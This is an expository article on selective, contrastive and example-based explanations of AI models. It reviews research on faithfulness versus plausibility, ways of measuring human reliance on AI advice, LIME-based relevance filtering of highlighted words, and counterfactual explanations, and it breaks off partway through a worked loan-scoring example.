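# Selective, incomplete and example-based explanations of AI models, and how well they can be checked

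## What human explanations are like and what it means to check a model's explanation

An explanation of an AI model is an account, meant for a person, of why the model produced an output or what some part of the model does. People want explanations because they usually cannot find the reasons by inspecting the model. A program that has learned from data may hold millions of interdependent numbers, and a single number rarely represents a reason. The research field of explainable AI develops methods for presenting a model's workings in a form people can follow, such as a picture with the important regions highlighted, a few similar past cases or a paragraph of text.

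Most of these methods show a few of many factors, and some show other cases instead. People explain things to one another in much the same way, and some researchers have urged designers to copy them because a short explanation is easier to read and to argue with. It is harder to say whether such explanations also help someone find out if a model behaves as intended, because the reason left out may be the one that would have shown a fault. Intended behaviour covers both what the developers or users want the model to do and the grounds on which they want it to decide.

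### How people explain things to each other

Much of the case for copying how people explain things comes from Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey of more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller drew four findings from them that he thought most AI researchers did not know. One is that explanations are contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why a thing happened usually has in mind something else that might have happened instead. Another is that they are selected. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and settle for one or two causes out of a possibly endless number. A third is that they are social, because the explainer fits the account to what the listener seems to believe already.

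The remaining finding is that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50% in an exam wants to know what she got wrong, and learns little from hearing that most of the class also got about 50%. Miller accepts that likelihood matters, but argues that the likeliest explanation is not always the best one for a person, and that a statistical pattern leaves people unsatisfied until they are told what caused it.

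Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, used three of these traits (contrastive, selective and social) to judge the methods of their day. They objected that most of the field built a simple approximation of a complicated model and called the approximation an explanation. They compared this with Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers because they know where it breaks down. A lay reader who sees a simplified model of a loan system doesn't know its limits, and may mistake a description of one small region for a description of the whole system. They wanted explanation to be a dialogue in which people could contest a decision. They also noted that explanation tools tend to select features by statistical weight, whereas a human explainer also considers what the listener cares about.

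### Why people leave most causes out

The most obvious reason explanations are selective is that complete ones would be too long. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car accident for an experiment. Miller reports that another psychologist, Denis Hilton, traced the story's causal chain and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, all of them relevant. A listener could not use an explanation that long and does not need one. Most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball stops without tracing its history back to the Big Bang.

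Listeners also know a good deal beforehand. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) gives the example of Bob, who asks Alice why she is so tanned and hears that she was just in Rome. Alice doesn't mention sunshine or time outdoors, and her answer is good largely because Bob can fill in both. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, the same true answer explains much less. Experiments show that people take the listener's knowledge into account when they explain something. In one that Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, a man charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some were told that the partner already knew about George's character, others that the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight. Participants chose the causes they thought their partner didn't know.

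That still leaves many candidates, and people choose among them in systematic ways. They prefer unusual causes to ordinary ones. Faulty seals seem a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both, because oxygen is present at every launch and faulty seals are not. People also prefer deliberate acts to accidents. They accept poison in a meal as the explanation of a death until they learn that somebody put it there, and then they cite the murderer's intention instead. They also favour causes that somebody could have changed. In another experiment, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who comes home late and finds his wife unconscious, after which she dies. Four events delayed him, and only one, a stop at a bar, was his own choice. Asked which event they would undo, participants overwhelmingly picked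 the bar, wherever it stood in the order. The choice also depends on point of view. When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to side with the truck driver's family in the accident story instead of the victim's family, people more often undid something the driver had done.

None of these criteria measures how much a cause contributed. An explainer who followed them strictly would leave out any factor that affected every case, even an objectionable one, because a constant factor never looks unusual.

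The philosopher Paul Grice described the wider habits of conversation to which this selecting belongs. His cooperative principle asks speakers to contribute what the shared purpose of the talk requires, and four maxims fill it in:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

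Listeners rely on these maxims more than they may realise. In an experiment that Miller recounts, people predicted a student's grades. Those who heard that he studied 31 hours a week, along with some irrelevant facts about him, predicted lower grades than those who heard only the hours. When he studied 3 hours a week, the irrelevant facts raised the predictions. Participants apparently assumed that any fact they were told was relevant. The effect disappeared in a follow-up where the experimenters said that they had picked the facts at random. Presumably, a listener who hears two reasons also assumes that no third one was worth mentioning.

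Selectivity may help people learn as well as save time. Some psychologists think people are picky about explanations because this steers them towards questions whose answers will be useful later. There is good evidence that curiosity works this way. People report more curiosity about a "why" question when they expect a useful answer, and in a task where researchers could calculate how much an answer was likely to teach, curiosity rose with the calculated amount. The evidence for satisfaction is weaker. People are satisfied by explanations they think they have learned from, but that feeling has only a modest and inconsistent relation to their scores on tests of what they learned. Researchers could also raise it with a sham assessment that labelled randomly chosen explanations as a good match for the reader. Defenders of the idea reply that the benefit may be indirect, since an unsatisfying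 answer keeps people asking. Someone checking a model therefore has reason not to stop just because an explanation feels complete.

### What explanations of AI models look like

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model rejects a woman's application for 10,000 euros. She or a bank employee might see any of several kinds of explanation.

A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For example, her existing debts pushed strongly towards refusal and her income slightly towards approval. LIME, a widely used method, switches parts of the input off and on, records how the model's output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the scores. One number per feature can hide the way features work together. Mittelstadt and colleagues give an example in which no single score for "wings" captures how someone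 identifies a creature. Someone who takes a creature with six legs and four wings for a bee will not change their mind on hearing that it has three wings, may switch to a fly if it has two, and will accept that it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings.

An example-based explanation shows other cases instead of stating reasons. The bank's software might find the three past applicants whom the trained model treats as most similar to this one, and show that two of them failed to repay. A free-text explanation is a sentence or two in ordinary language, such as "Her debts are too high for her income." A language model may also write a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before its answer.

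The attribution, the similar cases and the free text are usually post-hoc explanations, which means they are produced after the model has given its answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it looks like a record of the reasoning, but the order alone doesn't show that it is one.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Readers can easily confuse the two, but an explanation can have either without the other.

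Suppose the bank's model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. The bank has added a separate text generator, trained on reasons that loan officers wrote in the past, and it produces the sentence about her debts. The sentence is plausible, because she does have debts and loan officers do refuse people for them, but it is unfaithful to the model's decision. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose an attribution method correctly reports that the decision depended on the hour at which the application arrived. The model learned to use the hour because its training data came from a period when a fraud ring filed its applications at night. The bank needs this explanation, but the employee may find it absurd and conclude that the explanation tool is broken.

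Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a generator of this sort, which learns to explain from explanations that people have written. Such a system mainly produces plausible explanations, with no guarantee that they are faithful. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge acts on it with legal consequences. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about language models. It argues that their training favours explanations that sound right over explanations that are true of the model, and that researchers had tests for catching unfaithful explanations but no settled way to measure faithfulness.

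Asking people whether an explanation makes sense measures its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires intervention, a point that *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) stresses when it applies the distinction to chains of thought. In the bank's case, a tester would change the postcode, leave the debts alone, and see whether the refusal became an approval. An explanation can also contain only true statements and still omit the decisive factor, so researchers separate soundness (how far each statement in the explanation is true of the model) from completeness (how much of the model's reasoning it covers). *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) likens the pair to precision and recall.

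### Evaluating a model and calibrating trust in it

People use explanations to evaluate a model and to calibrate their trust in it, and an explanation's success at one is poor evidence of its success at the other. Evaluating a model means checking whether the explanation is true of the model and, if so, whether the model makes decisions for the intended reasons. Calibrating means matching their trust to the model's accuracy, ideally case by case, so they know when to follow it.

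The bank example shows that well-calibrated trust in a model can be very different from a correct evaluation of it. If postcodes happen to predict repayment, the model may be right most of the time. An employee who has learned roughly how often to follow it has well-calibrated trust, even without knowing that it sorts people by neighbourhood. A colleague who has discovered the postcode rule has evaluated the model correctly, but may be unable to tell which of today's decisions are wrong.

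Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a person may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best. Ratings of trust are therefore a weak guide to behaviour. In one experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. People who reported more reliance used the AI's explanations more and the underlying evidence less. These are correlations, so they do not show that reading explanations makes people more trusting.

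Behaviour is fairly easy to measure. Suppose an AI makes 100 yes/no decisions and gets 80 right. A person follows it in 76 of those 80 cases, and also in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. Over-reliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person accepts, is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Because the decisions are yes/no, the person gets the other 8 right by overriding the AI. Joint accuracy is therefore 76 plus 8 out of 100, or 84%. A bank that looked only at accuracy would see a four-point improvement over the AI alone and miss that the person had accepted three in five of the AI's mistakes.

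Appropriate reliance, on a common definition that *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites, means agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. The person in the example manages this 84 times out of 100. But the count cannot show whether the AI talked the person into the 12 errors or the person would have made them anyway. To find out, an experimenter has to get an answer before the advice appears. Schemmer and colleagues did this with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant read a review, classified it and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict (for one group with the influential words highlighted) and could change their mind. From the two answers come two measures:

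- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person stuck to the right answer.

Let two people, Anna and Ben, both produce the totals above, with different first answers.

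| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, own first answer wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 16 | 16 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 80% |
| AI wrong, own first answer right | 10 | 16 |
| Kept own answer | 8 | 8 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 60% |
| Joint accuracy | 84% | 84% |

The advice led Anna to abandon a correct answer only twice. In her other ten errors on cases the AI got wrong, she was already wrong before she saw its advice. Ben abandoned eight correct answers. He also could have scored higher than Anna, 96% against 90%, if each had always chosen the correct answer when either they or the AI had it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) calls for recording the person's own prediction before they see the AI's, for a related reason. Without it, nobody can work out how well the best combination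 of human and AI would have done.

Schemmer and colleagues leave cases like Anna's ten out of both measures, reasoning that when the person and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell who relied on whom. That is reasonable for a study of advice-taking, but for someone looking for a model's faults, those ten are still missed errors. They may be the hardest to catch, too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. Schemmer and colleagues also set a lower bar for appropriate reliance than the term suggests. The pair only has to do better than either the person or the AI alone, and both Anna and Ben pass. If the AI's errors followed no pattern, nobody could reach perfect scores. The best policy would be to always follow whichever party is more accurate on average, and explanations could not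 help people pick out the cases the AI gets wrong.

Researchers have not agreed on how to report appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Sixteen reported plain accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants. The choice of measure can change whether explanations appear to help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, and the experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

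### When the speaker may not be cooperative

Bob can rely on Alice's short answer because she has no reason to mislead him and would have mentioned it if something more unusual than Rome had caused the tan. Human explanations usually rest on this kind of assumption, which makes it safe to act on one or two selected causes. Someone checking a model can't start from that assumption, because they are looking for the very things a bad explanation would omit.

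Mittelstadt and colleagues noted early that the supplier of an explanation may want to create trust, while the recipient wants to understand a strange decision. The supplier also chooses what to show. A bank could attribute a refusal to an acceptable-sounding feature that stands in for a legally protected one. Awkward reasons can also disappear without anyone deciding to hide them, if a method is tuned until its users like its output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, frames this conflict in terms of game theory. The person wants to understand how the model decided, not to be persuaded that it decided well, even when it did, so a system that aims at plausibility has a different goal from the person it is explaining to.

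People have some defences against speakers who have a stake in what they say. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants got an account of a car accident from either a neutral bystander or the driver. They later recalled false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, even if they had seen the correct facts beforehand, but did not do so with the driver's account. This defence depends on knowing who is speaking and what they stand to gain. A chart of feature scores gives few clues about either, so a bank employee could easily read it as a neutral account.

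## Showing only the reasons a reader would find relevant or surprising

People choose their reasons with the listener in mind, and researchers have tried to make software do the same. The software needs candidate reasons, a guess about what the reader believes, and a rule for choosing among the reasons. The rule matters because the reasons that help someone do a task may differ from those that reveal the model's flaws.

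### Choosing what to say as a calculation

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, model an explainer, Alice, who is walking Bob to a shop when he asks why they are going this way. His question tells Alice that his picture of the town is wrong or incomplete. She infers what he is probably missing, partly from the earlier turns that he didn't ask about. She then gives each thing she might say, u, a value:

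V(u) = E[ p(e₀ | r(m, u)) + γ · p(e₁ | r(m, u)) + γ² · p(e₂ | r(m, u)) + … ]

Here m is Bob's current picture of the world and r(m, u) is his picture after he hears u. The event he asked about is e₀, and e₁, e₂ and so on are the events that follow. Each p is the probability Bob would give to an event, so a high value means the event no longer surprises him. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Alice cares about his later confusion, and E averages over the pictures Bob might have. Alice subtracts a penalty for length and another for each statement Bob already knows, since people can find such statements condescending. The higher the result, the more likely she is to say u.

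Suppose Alice turns east to reach a cash machine and will have to take a detour on the way back because a parade has closed Main Street. If she tells Bob "I need cash", his probability for the turn rises to 0.9, but his probability for the detour stays at 0.2. Adding "and Main Street is closed" raises the detour to 0.9 too. If γ, the weight on the detour, is 0.5, the short answer scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.0 and the long one scores 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. After subtracting 0.2 for each statement, the long answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.8. If Alice cares only about the present question (γ = 0), the short answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.5.

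Chandra and colleagues asked 100 people to choose Alice's statements in 15 such scenarios. The full formula accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people chose each statement, compared with 81% without the later events and 51% without the penalty for telling Bob what he already knows.

Two of the assumptions don't carry over easily to AI. The first is that Alice can say only true things, a rule the researchers built in. The second is that her success depends on how well Bob can predict what happens next. If that means the AI model's outputs, the formula favours reasons that make the model predictable. A designer could instead score Bob on his own task, such as judging a review or approving a loan. Alice should then say whatever leads him to the right answer, even if it tells him little about the model.

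### Where the word scores come from

Software that explains a text classifier often gets its candidate reasons from the attribution method LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single prediction by any classifier. For a film review, LIME makes thousands of variants by deleting random words, runs the classifier on each and chooses the simple formula g that minimises

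L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier and x is the review. The first term measures how badly g imitates f on texts close to x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each z is a variant of the review, and z′ records which words it keeps. The weight πₓ(z) shrinks as the variant becomes less like the original, so close variants count most. For text, g is the weighted sum that gives each word its score. The second term, Ω(g), keeps the explanation short by being zero if g uses at most K words and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first picks K words with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes weak weights to zero, and then fits the weights for those words.

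LIME is therefore already selective, keeping the words that best reproduce what the classifier does. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers that could use at most ten features for any one text, so they knew which features mattered. LIME's lists recovered over 90% of them. The scores still need some caution because they don't show how words work together and they carry sampling error from the random deletions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this error, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty is too large to overlook.

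### Predicting which words a reader would accept

The ten words LIME ranks highest for a film review may include "masterpiece", but also "this" and "cast". In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a second selection step based on what the reader would consider a good reason.

They first collect human judgements on ten reviews, chosen so that their important words appear in many other reviews. In the open-ended version, people write down the words that matter for judging whether each review is favourable. In the critique version, they see the words LIME picked and agree or disagree with each one.

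The researchers then used each person's roughly 100 judgements to train a small "belief prediction model", a logistic regression that predicts whether that person would call a word relevant. Each word is represented by numbers that reflect its typical use. Words with similar uses have similar numbers, so the model can make predictions about words the person never judged. People's explicit rejections were unreliable training data, because participants tended to reject any word that pointed against the overall tone of the review. The researchers instead used randomly chosen words that participants had not selected as examples of irrelevance.

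For each new review, the display highlights LIME's ten words, blue for positive and red for negative, with darker shades for stronger effects. It then greys out any word that the reader would find irrelevant, according to the belief prediction model.

In the first round, LIME chooses words by their effect on the classifier, but the belief prediction model used in the second round takes no information from the classifier and treats a word the same way in every review. It also makes mistakes. In the critique version, the ten words at the top of the greyed list included "this", "is" and "movie", but also "no", "not" and "bad", which plainly matter in a film review.

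### Relevant, abnormal or changeable

Relevance is only one of three goals that Lai and colleagues propose, all drawn from the psychology of how people select causes. A system that aims for abnormality puts forward reasons that the reader would find surprising. One that aims for changeability favours reasons that somebody could act on. The designer picks a goal to suit the use and then asks a matching question:

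| Reader's task | Goal | Who answers | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge whether a review is favourable | Relevance | Consumers | Which words matter for judging it? |
| Assess an applicant's loan risk | Relevance | Loan officers | How do the features rank in importance? |
| Audit a reoffending predictor for bias | Relevance | Auditors | Which features could make it unfair? |
| Debug a classifier | Abnormality | Engineers | Which features should it not use? |
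| Discover patterns in sales | Abnormality | Analysts | Which features have an unfamiliar link to sales? |
| Get a refused loan approved | Changeability | Applicants | Which features could you most easily change? |

Which reasons are relevant depends on the question the reader is asking, as the rows for loan officers and auditors show. A loan officer thinking about repayment would probably leave ethnicity off the list, while an auditor would put it first. Favouring reasons that the applicant can change can also make an auditor's job harder. An applicant can make fewer credit inquiries but can't change her age, so such a system would play down her age even if the bank had refused her because of it.

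Judgements about which reasons are relevant or surprising can come from the reader, a panel of similar people, or experts. Asking each reader tailors the selection to that person but takes time. Using a panel saves the reader this work but assumes that the reader would agree with the panel. Experts can help where ordinary readers don't know what is relevant. Lai and colleagues warn that a panel may not represent readers, and that developers could deliberately misrepresent readers' preferences.

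### Two experiments with film reviews

The researchers tested the relevance goal on a classifier they had deliberately trained on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It was right 85.2% of the time. In both experiments, people judged 20 reviews using the classifier's verdict and highlighted words, and the verdict was wrong for half of those 20.

Study 1 had 118 participants in three groups. One group saw LIME's original highlights, another saw highlights filtered by their own open-ended input, and the third saw highlights filtered by their own critiques. Neither accuracy (p = 0.09) nor over-reliance (p = 0.06) differed significantly between the groups, and the open-ended group did slightly worse than the others on both. People with filtered highlights felt they understood the AI better and found it more useful. They also found the work more mentally demanding, probably because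 they had to supply the judgements.

Part of the trouble was that people in the open-ended group named only 11.1 different words on average, compared with 51.9 in the critique group, and overwhelmingly chose positive ones. As a result, their filters sometimes greyed "best" and "like". The reviews were also a problem, because all the participants read the same 20 and their errors clustered in two of them.

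Study 2 therefore drew reviews at random for some of its 161 participants and kept the old set of 20 for the rest. Nobody had to give input, because a single filter used the majority judgements of the critique group from Study 1. On the random reviews, filtering brought a clear improvement:

| | Original highlights | Filtered highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |
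| Followed the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true label, AI wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true label, AI right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

Lai and colleagues report that people agreed with the AI in 69.0% of all cases with the original highlights and 63.3% with the filtered ones. The figures for following correct advice were calculated from these totals and the over-reliance rates, which is possible because the AI was right exactly half the time. With the filtered highlights, people rejected more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, so they didn't simply become more suspicious of it.

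On the fixed set, the filtered highlights produced no significant gain, and accuracy was again slightly lower with them. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the unusual reviews in that set, and the random sample is the better guide to reviews in general. Still, the improvement comes from one comparison between two groups of about 40 people. It would also be smaller in ordinary use, where the classifier is wrong about 15% of the time. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. Neither study included people who saw the verdict with no highlighted words, so the filtered highlights may have helped partly by removing a distraction that the original ones introduced.

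In Study 2, people also felt that they understood the AI better on both sets of reviews, but this finding rests on a single self-rating. People do not always prefer shorter explanations. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had 698 people rank six kinds of explanation for decisions described in written scenarios. Overall, participants ranked the complete explanation, which listed all the causes, highest for understandability, trust and usefulness. For loan refusals, however, they ranked shorter explanations higher when these compared the applicant with someone else or with a different version of herself. About a fifth of participants justified their rankings by naming particular features, and they often preferred an explanation because it cited something they already believed was important, such as income. A relevance filter trained on such judgements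 would favour plausible reasons regardless of how much they had influenced the model.

### What the extra accuracy came from

In the reviews that the classifier got wrong, filtering raised the share of highlighted words that supported the correct label by 7.6 percentage points. LIME's scores were the same with and without the filter, so this improvement came from the panel rather than the classifier. The panel's members knew which words express an opinion about a film, and filtering added that knowledge to an explanation of the model.

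Lai and colleagues more or less accept this. They cite theoretical work arguing that an attribution can only show how a model decides, and that people catch its errors by comparing this with their own sense of how the task works. A grey word shows them the result of that comparison. Lai and colleagues also doubt the benefit would appear in a task the panel knew little about. A display that ignored the classifier and highlighted opinion words from a dictionary might have helped just as much. No group in the study saw such a display, so the higher accuracy is weak evidence that people understood the classifier any better.

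One review in Study 1 praised a singer's performance, but the classifier labelled it negative. LIME marked "this" and "to" among the words that counted towards the negative label. The critique version greyed out both words, while the open-ended version left them red. People who saw the open-ended version were more likely to accept the wrong label.

Suppose another favourable review produces the scores below, and a total under zero means "negative".

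| Word | LIME score | Relevance display | Abnormality display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wonderful | +0.30 | Highlighted | Plain |
| moving | +0.15 | Highlighted | Plain |
| cheap | −0.20 | Highlighted | Plain |
| this | −0.25 | Grey | Highlighted |
| to | −0.15 | Grey | Highlighted |

The five scores add up to −0.15, so the classifier labels the review negative. The relevance display highlights only three words, whose scores add up to +0.25. As intended, a film fan who sees mostly praise next to a negative label suspects a mistake and gives the right answer.

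An auditor wants to know why the verdict was negative. The three highlighted words can't explain it, because on their own they favor a positive verdict. The words "this" and "to" made it negative, and they matter most to the auditor because they suggest that the classifier learned a chance pattern in its small training set. The auditor could check by deleting both words and running the classifier again. If the verdict changed, the fault would be real and would probably affect thousands of other reviews.

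Ribeiro and colleagues had used LIME to find this kind of fault. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, where such words didn't help. A filter trained on the question "Which words have to do with religion?" would have greyed out all three words and made the classifier look sensible.

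They also trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 25 mentioned it and only 3 still trusted the classifier. The study had no separate comparison group, but the change was large, and it depended on the explanation showing a reason nobody would have called relevant to identifying a wolf.

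### Greyed words and the abnormality goal

Lai and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Greying a word leaves it on the screen, so an attentive reader can still see that the classifier used it. They consider hiding words completely riskier because it loses information about how the model works. For debugging, they suggest keeping the original explanation and adding emphasis to the words the reader would accept.

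The reply is fair, but greying a word still removes the colour that showed the direction of its effect and the shade that showed its strength. In the invented review, "this" has a stronger effect than "cheap" but looks less important. Readers may also think they should ignore grey words. Neither experiment asked people to describe what was wrong with the classifier, so nobody knows how many noticed the pattern in the grey words.

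The abnormality goal would give the auditor a better display, using much the same judgements but putting "this" and "to" first. Lai and colleagues didn't test it, and they expected the input to be harder to collect because people find it difficult to list in advance everything a model shouldn't use. They suggested showing people actual explanations, preferably from cases where the model was wrong, and asking what looks odd.

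Reversing the existing relevance filter would cause false alarms, because it would flag "no", "not" and "bad" along with "this". A more serious problem is that bad reasons can look normal. If a loan model uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, a loan officer may consider postcode an ordinary factor. Neither a relevance filter nor an abnormality filter trained on that officer's judgements would flag it. A filter that judges words one at a time would also miss a classifier that counted "wonderful" against a film, because the word is relevant and only the direction of its effect is wrong.

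### Changing the model instead of the display

Once people have said that a word is a bad reason, a developer can stop the model from using it. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with the newsgroup classifier. Ten crowdworkers with no training in machine learning read its explanations and marked words to delete. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each person's deletions, showed each new version to five more people and repeated the step once more, ending with 250 classifiers. Each person spent under four minutes on a round. The resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages than the original. Lai and colleagues collected similar judgements but used them to change what the reader saw rather than the classifier.

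In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) suggest letting people also explain their own decisions to the AI. An expert could accept a model's answer but reject its reason, mark the features that should have counted, or describe a missing concept in words. They did not test these proposals in an experiment, and they note that getting a complex model to follow such corrections is an unsolved problem.

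A developer can also select the reasons before training the model, by choosing its features. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about signs of smoking in medical data. The researchers shortlisted the most informative features, kept the five that people understood best and trained a model on those alone. It was almost exactly as accurate as a model trained on the five most informative features regardless of how well people understood them.

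When people compared explanations from the two models side by side, they chose the one with familiar features as easier to understand in 185 of 300 comparisons for the phone data and 200 of 300 for the medical data. When other participants rated the explanations one at a time, their ratings did not differ significantly between the two models.

This approach avoids the problem with "this" and "to", because the explanation names all five features the model uses. But with less information, the five-feature models were less accurate on the medical data. They scored about 75.5% on a measure of accuracy that gives smokers and non-smokers equal weight, while a model with all 24 features averaged 83.1%. Familiar features also aren't always acceptable. The method kept age and gender among its five features for the medical data, and an auditor might object to either in another setting.

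### Choosing a format instead of reasons

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, use "selective" in another sense. Their software selects which kinds of explanation to show, without changing the content of each. They tested it on Quizbowl, a trivia game in which clues get easier during a question and players score by answering before their opponents. An AI suggested answers, and the software could turn on several aids, including highlighted words, similar past questions, a list of alternative answers and advice on when to answer.

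The software learned from results to predict how well a player would do on a question with each of 20 combinations of aids. It usually picked a promising combination and sometimes tried another to learn more. This is close to the formula for Alice and Bob, except that the software measured the benefit in game points and did not need to model what the player believed.

Twenty expert players and twenty crowdworkers took part. Both groups scored higher when the software chose which aids to show than when they saw every aid or a random selection. The experts also beat the AI playing alone. The crowdworkers roughly matched it, and they did only slightly better than when they saw every aid. With so few players, the smaller differences are uncertain. The software learned to rank highlighted words above similar questions, and similar questions above alternative answers, but this took about 60 questions.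 It learned only from points, so it would have dropped an aid that revealed a flaw in the AI if reading that aid made players too slow to win.

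## Explaining by comparison with another outcome

When people ask why something happened, it is often because they expected something else. Explanation software can use that expectation to decide what to leave out. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. The full question is "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, and only the differences between them are relevant to the answer.

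### How a contrast removes causes

Miller gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. That explanation works for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

*Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds a formal account on a rule from the philosopher Peter Lipton. To explain why P happened rather than Q, an explainer should cite a cause of P that had no counterpart in the events that led to Q not happening. If a classifier labels a picture "crow", a full answer might list the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. Someone who asks why it chose "crow" rather than "magpie" already knows that the animal is a bird, so the answer need only mention that a magpie would have white feathers. The explainer doesn't need to know the causes that the two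 cases share.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, applied this idea to software agents that choose actions from a tree of goals and plans. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) One agent wants coffee and fetches its own staff card to use the office kitchen. The full explanation for fetching the card has six parts:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- A staff card is available.
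- Its own card is available.
- Ann, whose office also has coffee, is out.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.

If the user asks why the system fetched its own card rather than a colleague's, the contrastive explanation keeps only two of the full explanation's six parts: its own card was available, and it prefers that card. The other four parts would apply equally if it had borrowed a colleague's card. Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations were on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one became.

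### The smallest change that alters the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the foil to occur. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations for automated decisions. The software looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

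where x is the real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software keeps raising λ until the output is close enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the size of a change as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or how far a typical person's value lies from the median. Dividing by it puts features such as income and years of employment on a common scale. This measure also tends to favour changing only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

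Take the woman who applied for a loan of 10,000 euros, and suppose that the bank's model calculates

score = 2 × income − 3 × debts − 20 × district

Income and debts are in thousands of euros. District is 1 for people in certain postcodes and 0 for everyone else. The model approves anyone who scores at least 30. The woman earns 34,000 euros, owes 8,000 and lives in one of those postcodes. Her score is 68 − 24 − 20 = 24, so the model refuses her.

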